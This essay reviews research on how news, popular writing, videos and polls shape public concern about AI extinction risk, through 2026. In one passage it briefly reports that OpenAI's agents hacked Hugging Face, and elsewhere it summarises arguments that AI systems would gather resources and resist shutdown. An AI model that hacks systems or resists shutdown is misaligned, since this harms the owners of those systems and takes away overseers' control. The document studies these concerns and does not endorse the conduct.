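The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners often make by pointing to eminent people who are worried, did worst of all in the AI Impacts test. A reader of the post suggested that participants may have become less worried because they moved towards the experts' estimate. The text said that experts gave extinction a substantial chance, "e.g. 5%", but the participants' own average was already 24%.

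Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) also reports disappointing results for warnings from company bosses. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen to a message. In late July 2026, the firm played conservative and liberal focus groups a script that cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as reasons to take catastrophe seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

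For the August groups, the firm replaced the three names with an account of how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. The firm calls the effect "sizable". People who would earlier have dismissed the danger as speculation now found it plausible, and many were horrified. Several brought up films, including *The Terminator* and *2001*.

The comparison is only suggestive, because Engagious published no sample sizes and changed more than the example between rounds. The new script also admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it complained that AI was "dehumanizing" people where the old one had said it was making them "dumber". The finding is still plausible, because an incident counters the objection that nothing of the kind has ever happened. It had less bearing on support for policy than campaigners might expect, since people in the first round supported all six proposed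 safety measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

### News, science fiction and conversation

In experiments, people are given things to read that they might never have chosen. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) looked at what people actually watch and read. They interviewed 1,205 of the 1,936 Americans from the experiment on sentences and pictures again about six months later, in September and October 2020. In the first interview, people had said how often they followed technology news, watched science fiction and talked about new technology.

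The researchers also asked what first came to mind at the mention of AI. Nearly half the answers were general, such as "robots" or "computers". Another 13% mentioned some danger, 11% mentioned science fiction and 9% mentioned benefits. Only 56 people, about 3%, mentioned AI taking over or ending the world. News coverage during those months was more positive about AI than the public was. By the researchers' count, 55% of it presented AI as progress and 33% as a danger, so people were not simply repeating the balance of the coverage.

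People who followed technology news more often were more likely to mention both the benefits and the dangers of AI, and their support for AI tended to grow more. After adjusting for earlier attitudes, politics, education and other differences, those who followed technology news almost every day ended up about 0.3 points more supportive than those who rarely did, on a five-point scale. This difference is larger than the effect of the hopeful sentence, as one would expect from a regular habit. But people chose how much of this news to follow, and those who followed it closely may have become more supportive of AI for other reasons.

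Neither watching science fiction nor talking about technology made a clear difference on its own, but people who often did both tended to become less supportive. People who combined either habit with technology news tended to become more supportive. Brewer and colleagues think that people get topics of conversation from news or films, and that talking then strengthens whatever impression they took from them. Including these combinations in the model increased the share of differences between people that it could explain by less than one percentage point.

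The coverage has changed since 2020, so its effect may have changed direction too. According to Biały and colleagues, a later survey by the same team linked AI news to both trust and fear.

### The case that the effects are weak

Some scholars have doubted the power of the media since the 1940s, when researchers studying elections found that voters took their lead mainly from influential people in their communities. Trippenbach and colleagues think this may help explain why logical arguments about extinction have not stirred the public.

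Much of the evidence on AI fits that view. Two-thirds of the AI Impacts participants did not change their answers. In Brewer's survey, people's views in the spring were the best predictor of their views in the autumn. Real coverage also contains competing messages, and people who read both the hopeful and the alarming sentence ended up close to those who read neither. Coverage also cannot persuade people it does not reach, and most people in the August focus groups had never heard of the Hugging Face hacking, a few weeks after it had been national news.

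A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center offers the most systematic support. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked a national panel of Americans which news outlets they used, and later what they thought of climate scientists, AI scientists and scientists in general, on matters such as honesty, competence and benefit to the country. The table shows how much of the difference between people's views a statistical model could explain using political ideology alone, and using ideology and media use together.

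| Whom people judged | Year | Ideology alone | Ideology and media use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate scientists | 2023 | 31% | 49% |
| Scientists in general | 2024 | 20% | 35% |
| | 2025 | 17% | 38% |
| AI scientists | 2024 | 7% | 17% |
| | 2025 | 2% | 7% |

Knowing someone's media habits improves a guess about their view of climate scientists by about 18 percentage points. For AI scientists in 2025, the improvement was only about 5 points. Changes in people's media habits probably don't explain the smaller figure. The researchers asked about those habits in March 2023, almost two years before the last survey, but the same delay applied to scientists in general, and media use still added about 21 points for them.

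The survey shows that it matters little *which* outlets people use. Fox News viewers and readers of centrist newspapers disagree about the climate partly because they hear different things about it. But if all outlets cover AI in roughly the same worried tone, they could make everyone more worried, and comparing their audiences would not reveal the effect. Respondents of all kinds gave AI scientists poor marks for avoiding unintended consequences, 2.33 out of 5 in 2025, against 2.85 for scientists in general. Walter and colleagues note that these low ratings are consistent with the media's growing attention to AI's dangers, and say that others should test whether one causes the other.

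Opinion can also shift over years in ways that no single article could produce. In December 2022, about 7% of American participants in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys named AI, without prompting, among three likely causes of human extinction. By April 2023 the figure was about 12%, a 78% increase that the Observatory mistakenly reported as 178%. It reached 24% in the Observatory's later surveys and then 34% in an update. The participants were people who answer online surveys for money, and they tend to be more educated and more left-wing than the public. AI also improved enormously over the period, and many people tried it for themselves, so coverage cannot explain the whole increase.

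The sceptics are right that a single exposure to coverage does little to change beliefs. They have not shown that years of coverage also do little, and they could hardly show it by comparing audiences or testing one more article.

### Duration and understanding

Nearly all these experiments measured opinion within minutes. The Existential Risk Observatory cited earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted, but did not follow up with its own participants. The dispute about coverage depends heavily on how quickly the effect fades. A front page about extinction changes little if its effect disappears within a week, unless others keep following it, but even small effects could add up if half of each remains.

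No experiment has exposed people to weeks of coverage, as happens when AI dominates the news. By 2024, comparison groups had already spent more than a year reading about ChatGPT and its dangers, so experiments since then can only measure what one more article adds. The first few articles people read may have mattered much more.

Researchers in these studies also relied on what people said they would do, and did not check whether readers went on to write to a politician, join a group or even read another article.

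The biggest gap in these studies is in measuring what people understand. AI Impacts asked its participants whether they understood the argument they were given, but did not ask them to explain it. When an article makes people more worried, the results cannot distinguish worry about a badly chosen goal from worry about a hostile robot. To test whether stories about evil robots mislead people about the danger, a researcher could give one group a faithful summary of Bostrom's argument and another group a story about hateful machines, then ask both a month later why AI might be dangerous.

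## How newcomers first meet the arguments

In most experiments on AI coverage, participants read or watch only one item. Outside the laboratory, some people keep reading, and a few end up working on AI safety. Many of them begin with a blog post, a talk, a video or a friend, and rarely with a philosophy book. The version they meet first may lack steps that Bostrom considered essential.

### What Bostrom wanted his book to do

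Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* for no particular audience other than an earlier version of himself. He told Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, that he had three aims. He wanted people to take seriously the idea that success in AI research could be the most important event in human history and could carry an existential risk. He also wanted to break the problem of controlling AI into smaller questions researchers could start on, and to give readers a more realistic picture of humanity's future. By the time of the interview, he thought he had achieved the first aim and that the subject needed bright researchers more than further alarm.

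Popular versions of the arguments mostly serve to raise concern, since a talk can hardly lay the groundwork for a research programme. Bostrom worried that if this was done clumsily, AI developers might feel that people were painting them as villains and unite in denying that there was any risk. He also found the hopeful half of his argument hard to convey, and compared the attempt to living in a room with a low ceiling.

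### Essays, talks and videos

In 2015, Tim Urban's blog Wait But Why gave the hopeful scenario as much room as the frightening one. Urban pictured every species walking along a balance beam, with extinction on one side and immortality on the other. Bostrom calls extinction an attractor state because species that fall into it never return. Immortality would be a second attractor state, and superintelligence might tip humanity into either one.

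In Wait But Why's *Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, Urban illustrates the danger with a story about Turry, a machine that writes notes for a company called Robotica. Turry becomes superintelligent, everyone on Earth dies, and Turry starts turning the galaxy into notes. The story adds characters and a plot to the paperclip example. Urban then corrects the usual misunderstanding of "friendly" AI, explaining that the term means an AI that has a good effect on humanity, whatever its personality.

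Specialists accepted some inaccuracy in introductions that reached many readers. Muehlhauser (2015), in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, thought the blog's essays were probably among the most-read introductions to the subject in years. He generally agreed with them but wrote that "lots of details" needed correcting or clarifying. A few weeks later the Future of Life Institute recommended them anyway, and Guan (2015), in *Wait But Why*, called them "a perfect primer for the layperson".

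Two TED talks compressed the argument further. Bostrom's 2015 talk kept the problem of specifying goals. His examples were an AI that might put electrodes in people's faces if told to make them smile, and King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. The writer Sam Harris spent more of his 2016 talk on whether superintelligence will arrive. He asked the audience to grant that intelligence is information processing, that people will keep improving their machines, and that humans are nowhere near the limit of possible intelligence. If so, people will eventually build something far smarter than themselves, however slow the progress. To explain the danger, he relied mostly on the familiar comparison to people who destroy an anthill without hating the ants. A viewer of his talk could leave convinced that superintelligence is coming without knowing why engineers couldn't just give it decent goals.

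Many newcomers now start with *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025, or with a video about it. The scenario follows a fictional AI company month by month and has two endings. The AI kills everyone in one, while in the other people slow AI development in time to keep control, though only a few of them hold it. AI in Context, a video channel run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, dramatised the story that summer.

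A detailed story about how AI could kill people answers the complaint that nobody explains how it would happen. Each added detail makes the danger easier to imagine but the whole sequence less likely. When the title includes a year, that date becomes the most memorable part of the argument, so a viewer who sees the year pass without catastrophe may conclude that the rest was wrong too.

### Two versions compared

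Urban's essays and Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) are written for people who know nothing about the subject. Both keep two of Bostrom's main premises but differ on most of the rest. The two premises are that being intelligent doesn't give a machine human values, and that almost any goal gives a machine reason to gather resources and resist shutdown.

| | Urban's essays | Yudkowsky and Soares's book |
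|---|---|---|
| How AI gets ahead | It improves itself, perhaps within hours | Companies keep training more capable systems |
| Where the dangerous goal comes from | Programmers choose a harmless goal, and the machine pursues it to the extreme | Training produces goals that nobody chose |
| Good outcomes | Immortality, with about as much weight as extinction | Little weight unless people stop first |
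| Certainty | The outcome will be extreme but could go either way | Extinction is all but certain if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's |
| Remedy | More care, attention and research | A worldwide halt |

The origin of the AI's goal matters most because it determines what readers will see as a solution. Turry does what her makers asked, so the obvious lesson is to ask more carefully. Yudkowsky and Soares say that companies couldn't install the right goal even if they knew how to write it down, because engineers grow an AI through training instead of building it piece by piece. They compare this to evolution, which shaped humans to reproduce but produced people who use contraception. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares discussed how far that analogy holds and whether the "death sentence" is a realistic prediction or a worst-case thought experiment.

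*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) drops Bostrom's qualifications and keeps only the condition in its title. Yudkowsky and Soares are stating their own view, so this isn't distortion. But a newcomer who takes the book as a summary of what worried experts think will overestimate how certain most of them are.

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) builds the argument from familiar technology, such as social media, biased algorithms and self-driving cars, where software already does what its makers specified instead of what they wanted. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* compared the book closely with *Superintelligence* and found that it "somehow makes risk from superintelligence not sound weird". Russell argues only that if technology keeps advancing, machines will at some point be smarter than people, and that badly designed ones would then be a serious risk. He doesn't assume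 a very fast takeoff or swarms of nanobots.

As a remedy, Russell proposes that a machine should treat a person's instructions as evidence of what the person wants, and never be quite sure it has understood. If its owner reached for the off switch, the machine would infer that it must be doing something wrong and let itself be switched off. The reviewer noted that Russell had no working example of a system that could handle the harder cases.

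Russell uses present harms to explain long-run scenarios, which complicates the criticism that such scenarios draw attention away from present harms. However, the reviewer thought he overstated several of these harms, including deepfakes and radicalisation by algorithms, with qualifications that only a careful reader would notice. An account that is more restrained about superintelligence can still exaggerate other dangers.

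### What people remember as their way in

In late 2020 the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, asked 217 people how they had first come across effective altruism or related ideas, including Bostrom's work on existential risk. Most of them worked on the long-term future or were interested in doing so. Their median age at that first encounter was 20, and the median year was 2015. Another person played some part in 36% of cases, for example by recommending a website. About 4% had started in a class at school or university, more than had started with Bostrom's work. Several named Urban's blog, which the foundation's analyst thought surprisingly effective.

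The foundation's 2023 survey asked about careers instead. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya reports that 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, listed the four biggest influences on their path without prompting.

| Influence | Share who listed it |
|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
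| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 5% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 4% |

Asya manages grants for groups like those at the top of the list and was arguing for more people to work in them. Still, in these people's memories, books evidently mattered less than contact with other people. The two often worked together. In the accounts Asya collected, someone gave Marius Hobbhahn a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He trained in machine learning to prepare for safety work and eventually founded the research group Apollo. Another respondent received Ord's *The Precipice* on arriving at Harvard, then met weekly in a dining hall with students who talked about existential risk.

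The ways newcomers first meet the arguments change quickly. In 2014, 39% of effective altruists surveyed said LessWrong had introduced them to the movement. In 2024, fewer than 10% said so, and personal contacts and 80,000 Hours were the most common answers. The movement also focuses on poverty and animals, so these figures are only a rough guide to how people meet arguments about AI.

The evidence is thinner for AI safety itself. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, a forum post, drew on a 2021 survey of people interested in the field. The survey's organiser estimated that half of the respondents came from the audience of Robert Miles, who makes explanatory videos on YouTube. The organiser based this estimate on the timing of the responses, so it shows only who answered the survey. Many of the respondents from Miles's audience may have heard of AI safety before they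 found him.

Many AI researchers are new to these arguments too. When the researcher Vael Gates interviewed nearly 100 of them, only 39% had heard of AI alignment. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that only 21% of surveyed AI experts had heard of instrumental convergence, and that the experts least concerned about AI risk were the least familiar with such ideas. This may be because learning the arguments made people worry, or because worried people sought them out.

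### Who is missing

Everyone in the foundation's surveys had stayed. For the 2020 survey, staff and advisers invited people whose careers they thought promising. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose calls the results "primarily data about success stories" and points out that the sample would not have included anyone the ideas had wholly repelled. Some people do seem to have been repelled. Even those who stayed responded negatively to organisations and writings associated with the rationalists more often than to others.

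The surveys also miss people who understood the argument and rejected it, and people who were persuaded but kept their jobs as nurses or accountants. The respondents came disproportionately from a few places. Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40% to 55% of the benefit that respondents attributed to local and university groups.

Nobody can tell which source works best without knowing how many people encountered each one. Suppose a million people read an essay and ten of them change careers, while a hundred people join a student group and ten of them also change careers. The essay and the group would look equally effective in a survey of those twenty people. The survey would also leave out the other 999,990 readers, whom the essay may have bored or misled.

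### Minutes of video per dollar

YouTube does at least publish its view counts. Austin and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, used them in September 2025 to compare channels by the viewing time they produced for each dollar spent:

quality-adjusted minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message

The estimates used view counts and video lengths from YouTube and assumed that people watch about a third of a video unless its creator supplied better data. Viewing minutes were then adjusted using judgements of how influential the viewers are, how well the video conveys its point, and how much the rater wants that point to spread. Good channels produced 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Videos of 5 to 30 minutes generally did better than long podcasts or very short clips.

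The results depend heavily on judgement. Miles's channel had cost an estimated $1 million over ten years and produced about 31.6 million minutes of viewing, or 32 minutes per dollar. Austin and Abramovitch gave his audience a weight of 12 because so many people in the field named him first and a few said they owed their careers partly to his videos, which raises the figure to about 380. Without any weights, his videos still produced about four times as much viewing per dollar as paying YouTube to promote an existing video, which yields roughly 8 minutes per dollar.

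The data were also unreliable. A creator of short videos replied in the comments that the comparison had undercounted their viewing time tenfold and overstated the costs, and that the correct score was 389, not 18. The creator also said that viewers watched only about 12% of the creator's most popular podcasts, while Austin and Abramovitch had assumed a third.

Other critics objected to the measure itself. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* argued that viewing time is the wrong thing to count if the aim is to get people to act. Percy, another commenter, pointed out that YouTube provides no data on whether viewers understood a video or changed their beliefs, so the comparison measured the cost per view. AI in Context spent about $126,000 on its video, including staff time, but its viewing figures cannot show how many people could explain afterward why the AI in the story turned on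 its makers.

### The fidelity argument

Some people who want these ideas to spread would rather they spread slowly. Vaughan (2017) argued for this approach in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, written for the Centre for Effective Altruism. A method of communication has high fidelity if it conveys complex ideas without distorting them. Vaughan judged methods by how many ideas they can cover, in how much depth, whether people might change their minds in that setting, and whether the speaker can correct misunderstandings. A long private conversation does well on all four criteria, while a political argument on Twitter fails on all of them.

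Vaughan's example was "earning to give", the idea that some people can do more good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of their salary. MacAskill had set out the conditions for this in a 15-page philosophy paper. Newspapers turned the idea into headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." The Centre then moved away from the mass media and towards books, podcasts and conferences.

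The worry is that people who hear a crude version of an idea before they hear a good argument for it may dismiss the idea and ignore the good argument later. A movement could therefore gain supporters this year but have fewer in the long run.

Those who favour wide reach answer that hardly anyone looks for a careful version of the arguments before meeting a rough one. Miles's videos and Urban's essays led people to longer works, and a new organisation may gain more from slightly inaccurate coverage than from none. The importance of accuracy also depends on what a misunderstanding would lead people to do. Someone who half understands superintelligence may decide that their country has to build it first, whereas someone who half understands an appeal for malaria nets may still buy a net.

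Both sides are thinking mainly about recruits. A movement that needs a few hundred good researchers can sensibly put conferences ahead of press coverage. But voters who have to judge a law on AI will not attend a conference, so they will get most of their information from low-fidelity sources. Vaughan also assumed that many people would like the ideas if they understood them, but Robin Hanson understood Bostrom's argument very well and did not accept it.

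Conversation may convey arguments less accurately than Vaughan supposed. In the telephone-game experiments on triclosan and nuclear power, people talking to one another left out facts and added alarm. The difference probably depends on who is talking, since an expert can correct a listener's mistake on the spot, but a friend who heard the argument from another friend may not notice it.

### Whether first impressions last

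Vaughan's worry matters only if first impressions are hard to change. In *A Difficult Topic*, Bostrom (2015) thought people formed opinions about thinking machines too quickly and tended "to assimilate any complex new idea to a familiar cliché".

Psychologists have found that people can keep believing something after the evidence for it has been discredited. In a 1975 experiment, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to distinguish real suicide notes from fictitious ones, and told them at random that they had done well or badly. The researchers then revealed that the scores were invented. Students who had received high scores still rated their ability more highly than those who had received low ones.

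Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert found something similar in 1994 with reports of a warehouse fire. Participants read that paint and gas cylinders had been stored in a cupboard, and later that the cupboard had been empty. Many still blamed the paint and gas for the fire. They did so less when the correction gave another cause, such as arson.

If the same holds for AI, telling people that the danger has nothing to do with hateful robots will have little effect by itself, because it doesn't explain why a machine would harm anyone. The story of Turry offers an explanation. But the comparison with AI is as loose as Baum's with global warming, because nobody can yet check how a superintelligence would behave.

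Newcomers may also become confident quickly. Before Soares's talk at Harvard, people who knew little about the subject estimated the risk at about the same level as people who knew a lot, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. An hour later, the 15 people who had heard only a little about it beforehand raised their estimates by an average of 12 percentage points. Their confidence rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the audience as a whole.

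None of these surveys or experiments followed newcomers from their first article or talk onwards. *Your specific attitudes towards AI safety* announced a survey that would compare people's first impressions with their current views, but people who already hold a view may misremember how they came to it.

The accounts Asya collected suggest that some parts of a first impression last longer than others. One researcher, Adam, knew from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening but assumed that nobody would build it in his lifetime. Another, Ryan, read LessWrong at school but began to expect human-level AI soon only when he came across the idea again around 2020. Both kept the idea for years without acting on it. While at university, Adam watched language models improve and became convinced that the problem was urgent.

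## Public opinion before and after the coverage of September 2026

In the second week of September 2026, millions of people came across the idea of human extinction from AI, mostly through one resignation post and the news stories about it. Polls later that month found that most Americans were concerned about the danger. But many had been concerned for years, and pollsters rarely used the same question before and after the post, so it is hard to tell how many people the coverage persuaded.

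### The resignation and its reach

Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September. In a post on X, he accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The story grew when Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Axios quoted Hubinger as saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade and said Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. CBS and the BBC covered the story, and Geoffrey Hinton defended Hubinger's figure on *Newsnight*.

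Politicians responded within two days. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, said AI companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first", according to Axios. Representative Ted Lieu renewed his call for an AI kill switch, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for other senators. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses the need to beat China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening", but President Trump dismissed the warnings. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

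Insiders had given similar warnings before, to much smaller audiences. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares several of them. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril", made when he left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, drew about 1 million views in 48 hours. Coxon's post passed 100 million within days, and Axios put the figure as high as 142 million.

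Fame doesn't explain the difference. Hinton was far better known than Coxon when he left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risk, and his warning had less effect on politicians. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development. Their letter did not get a comparable reaction either.

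View counts can also exceed the number of people who saw a post, because X counts a view each time the post appears on a user's screen, even if the user scrolls past it. Lichtenberg confused views with accounts when he wrote of "over 100 million accounts on X".

Lichtenberg explains the reaction mainly by the public having become more willing to listen. When Hinton left Google, few people opposed data centres. By September 2026, a Reuters/Ipsos survey found that 64% of Americans thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. Sharma's post appeared just as opposition was becoming the majority view, perhaps too early to benefit from it.

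### Availability cascades

Lichtenberg also suggests that the alarm may have reinforced itself through what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People judge a claim partly by how easily it comes to mind. When many people repeat a claim, others remember it more easily, find it more plausible and repeat it too. Journalists then report that everyone is talking about it, which makes it even more memorable.

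A cascade can grow without new evidence, so it can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. Sharma and Coxon gave much the same warning, and it did not become a hundred times more likely to be true between February and September. But critics can't refute the warning by calling the alarm contagious.

A related idea is the information cascade, in which sensible people can end up copying one another. Suppose a hundred people decide in turn whether to believe a claim. Each has a private hint that is right 60% of the time and can see what earlier people decided. If the first two believe the claim, the third should too, even if their own hint points the other way, because two hints outweigh one. Everyone after that faces the same choice, so all hundred people agree on the basis of two hints. The chance that the first two hints are both wrong is about one in six.

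The agreement among Anthropic's researchers was stronger evidence than this. Hubinger worked there and could judge for himself whether the company had a plan for controlling superintelligence, as could his colleague Joe Benton, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Their agreement that AI might kill everyone is weaker evidence, since people who work together have usually heard the same arguments. Strangers who reposted their statements added no evidence.

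Lichtenberg did not test whether a cascade took place. To establish that one did, researchers would have to show that people found the claim more plausible because they had met it repeatedly, not because the arguments had persuaded them. He notes that a cascade can make agreement look wider than it is. Opinion polls help to check this because they include people who never post anything.

### What pollsters asked

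YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) began the longest series of polls on extinction from AI. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reported a late-2024 survey with the same wording, and YouGov (2025) added two more results. In early 2026, YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) asked about "a technology" instead of AI.

Other pollsters asked different questions. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) had people choose the single most likely cause of human extinction, while YouGov let them choose up to three (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Yahoo News asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). The magazine The Argument asked registered voters about extinction a few months before the resignation (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and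 don't care*, 2026). Pew Research Center (2026) has tracked feelings about AI in daily life since 2021, without mentioning extinction.

Three polls came soon after the resignation. Public First conducted one for Politico, and The Express Tribune summarised it in *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The others were CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and Quinnipiac University's September poll.

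In the table, quotation marks show the pollsters' own words.

| Dates | Pollster or report | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | YouGov | How concerned people are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | The single likeliest cause of human extinction | 4% chose AI |
| 20 November 2023 | YouGov | Same as on 3 April 2023 | 43% concerned |
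| 27 November–3 December 2024 | MarketingProfs | Same | 36% concerned |
| March 2025 | YouGov | Same | 37% concerned |
| 27–30 June 2025 | YouGov | Same | 43% concerned |
| 14–16 August 2025 | YouGov | Up to three things "most likely to cause human extinction" | 16% chose robots or AI |
| October 2025 | Yahoo News | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| 18 February–1 March 2026 | YouGov | How concerned people are that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% concerned |
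| 29 May–3 June 2026 | Jain | How likely humanity is to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| 22–28 June 2026 | Pew Research Center | How "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel | 52% more concerned than excited |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Politico | How great the risk is that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity | 63% at least a moderate risk |
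| Published 18 September 2026 | CBS News | Whether people worry that AI will act on its own to harm people | Most do |
| Published 30 September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | How concerned people are that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The June and September polls asked about different things, so the table's figures of 27% and 63% do not establish that belief in the danger rose. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% would not call extinction likely, but might well call it a moderate or even a significant risk. Both results could therefore have come from a public whose views had not changed.

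Politico's 63% figure combines the 17% who said it was "almost certain" that AI would destroy humanity, the 20% who saw a "significant" risk and the 26% who saw a moderate one. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described all three groups as afraid, although Politico had asked how large the risk was.

The YouGov series is more useful because the wording stayed the same. Concern fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% or 37% by the winter of 2024–25, then rose to 43% by June 2025. The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction made front-page news between the first two polls, yet concern was slightly lower in the second. If that coverage alarmed people, the effect had mostly worn off within six months, or something else had offset it. The series begins after ChatGPT became popular, so it would miss any earlier rise.

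### How wording moves the figures

In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race, and Rethink Priorities estimated that 4% considered AI the most likely cause of extinction. Nuclear war was the top choice in the Rethink Priorities poll, at 42%. The two results are compatible because someone who feared AI almost as much as nuclear war would have counted among YouGov's 46% but not among the 4%.

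Poll respondents can also say they are concerned about any number of dangers. In a second poll that April, YouGov asked about nine possible causes of extinction. AI came fifth, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. A quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes. Some of the 46% who were concerned about AI may therefore have been only mildly worried and never have thought about it before being asked.

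Naming a specific cause of human extinction seems to raise concern by itself. YouGov found that 43% of respondents were concerned about the end of the human race in general, but 66% were concerned when asked about nuclear weapons causing it. These answers make little sense as considered judgements, since anyone worried that nuclear weapons will end humanity has reason to worry about humanity ending.

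The time limit in a poll question also affects the answers. YouGov set no limit, and 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity. Rethink Priorities estimated that 22% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within ten. Hubinger's warning was about the next decade, so the 9% figure is the closest match, although it predates the warning by more than three years. None of the September polls in the table set a ten-year limit.

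Changing the order of the questions made less difference. Critics of YouGov's first poll pointed out that it had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity" shortly before asking about extinction. In its second poll, YouGov moved that passage later and let people answer that extinction from AI was impossible. The share who were concerned was 46% in both polls.

Support for slowing AI depends on which choices pollsters offer. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing development and continuing it, 48% chose a pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, while another 47% wanted them to slow down. A campaigner could therefore honestly report that 30%, 48% or 77% of Americans want restraint, depending on which poll they cite and whether they count slowing down.

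### A growing political gap

In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI causing human extinction, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In YouGov's latest poll, the figures were 61% and 44%. The 19-point rise among liberals is very unlikely to be due to chance, because even with only 300 liberals interviewed, the margin of error would be about 6 points either way.

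YouGov's summary, which was online by 15 September, doesn't give the interview dates, so the rise among liberals may have come before or after Coxon's resignation. At least some of the gap seems to be older. In the poll of February and March 2026 about "a technology", 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. But in October 2025, Clearer Thinking found that people's politics had no statistically significant effect on their overall concern about AI.

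The size of the partisan gap depends on how strong a statement people are asked to agree with. YouGov (2026) found in May that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on interviews from 18 to 21 September, reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". Many Republicans evidently accept the risk exists but think it is less severe.

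The gap can reverse. When YouGov let people choose up to three likely causes of extinction in August 2025, 18% of Republicans chose AI, compared with 12% of Democrats. This was probably because 56% of Democrats used one of their choices on climate change, while only 12% of Republicans did. Rethink Priorities had found the same pattern two years earlier.

Before September, voters did not clearly prefer either party on AI. Fox News (2026) found in April that 51% thought Democrats would handle it better and 46% preferred Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. Trump's dismissal of the warnings may push his supporters further from Democrats on the issue, since people often follow their party's leaders. But the rise since 2023 was entirely among liberals, and the pollsters did not ask them why they had changed their minds.

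### What the coverage can explain

The best evidence from before and after the resignation is a Quinnipiac poll question about everyday life. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. If the coverage had turned people against AI in general, this figure should have risen. But people can come to fear superintelligence without expecting AI to make shopping or work worse, so the result is weak evidence of how the coverage affected fears of extinction.

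General concern also had limited room to grow. In March, Quinnipiac had found that 80% of Americans were already very or somewhat concerned about AI, as Texas Scorecard (2026) reported.

Even if belief in the danger did rise in 2026, several things other than coverage of extinction could explain it, including fear for jobs. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Gallup (2026) found a smaller rise, from 73% to 79% in a year. These increases came before Coxon resigned.

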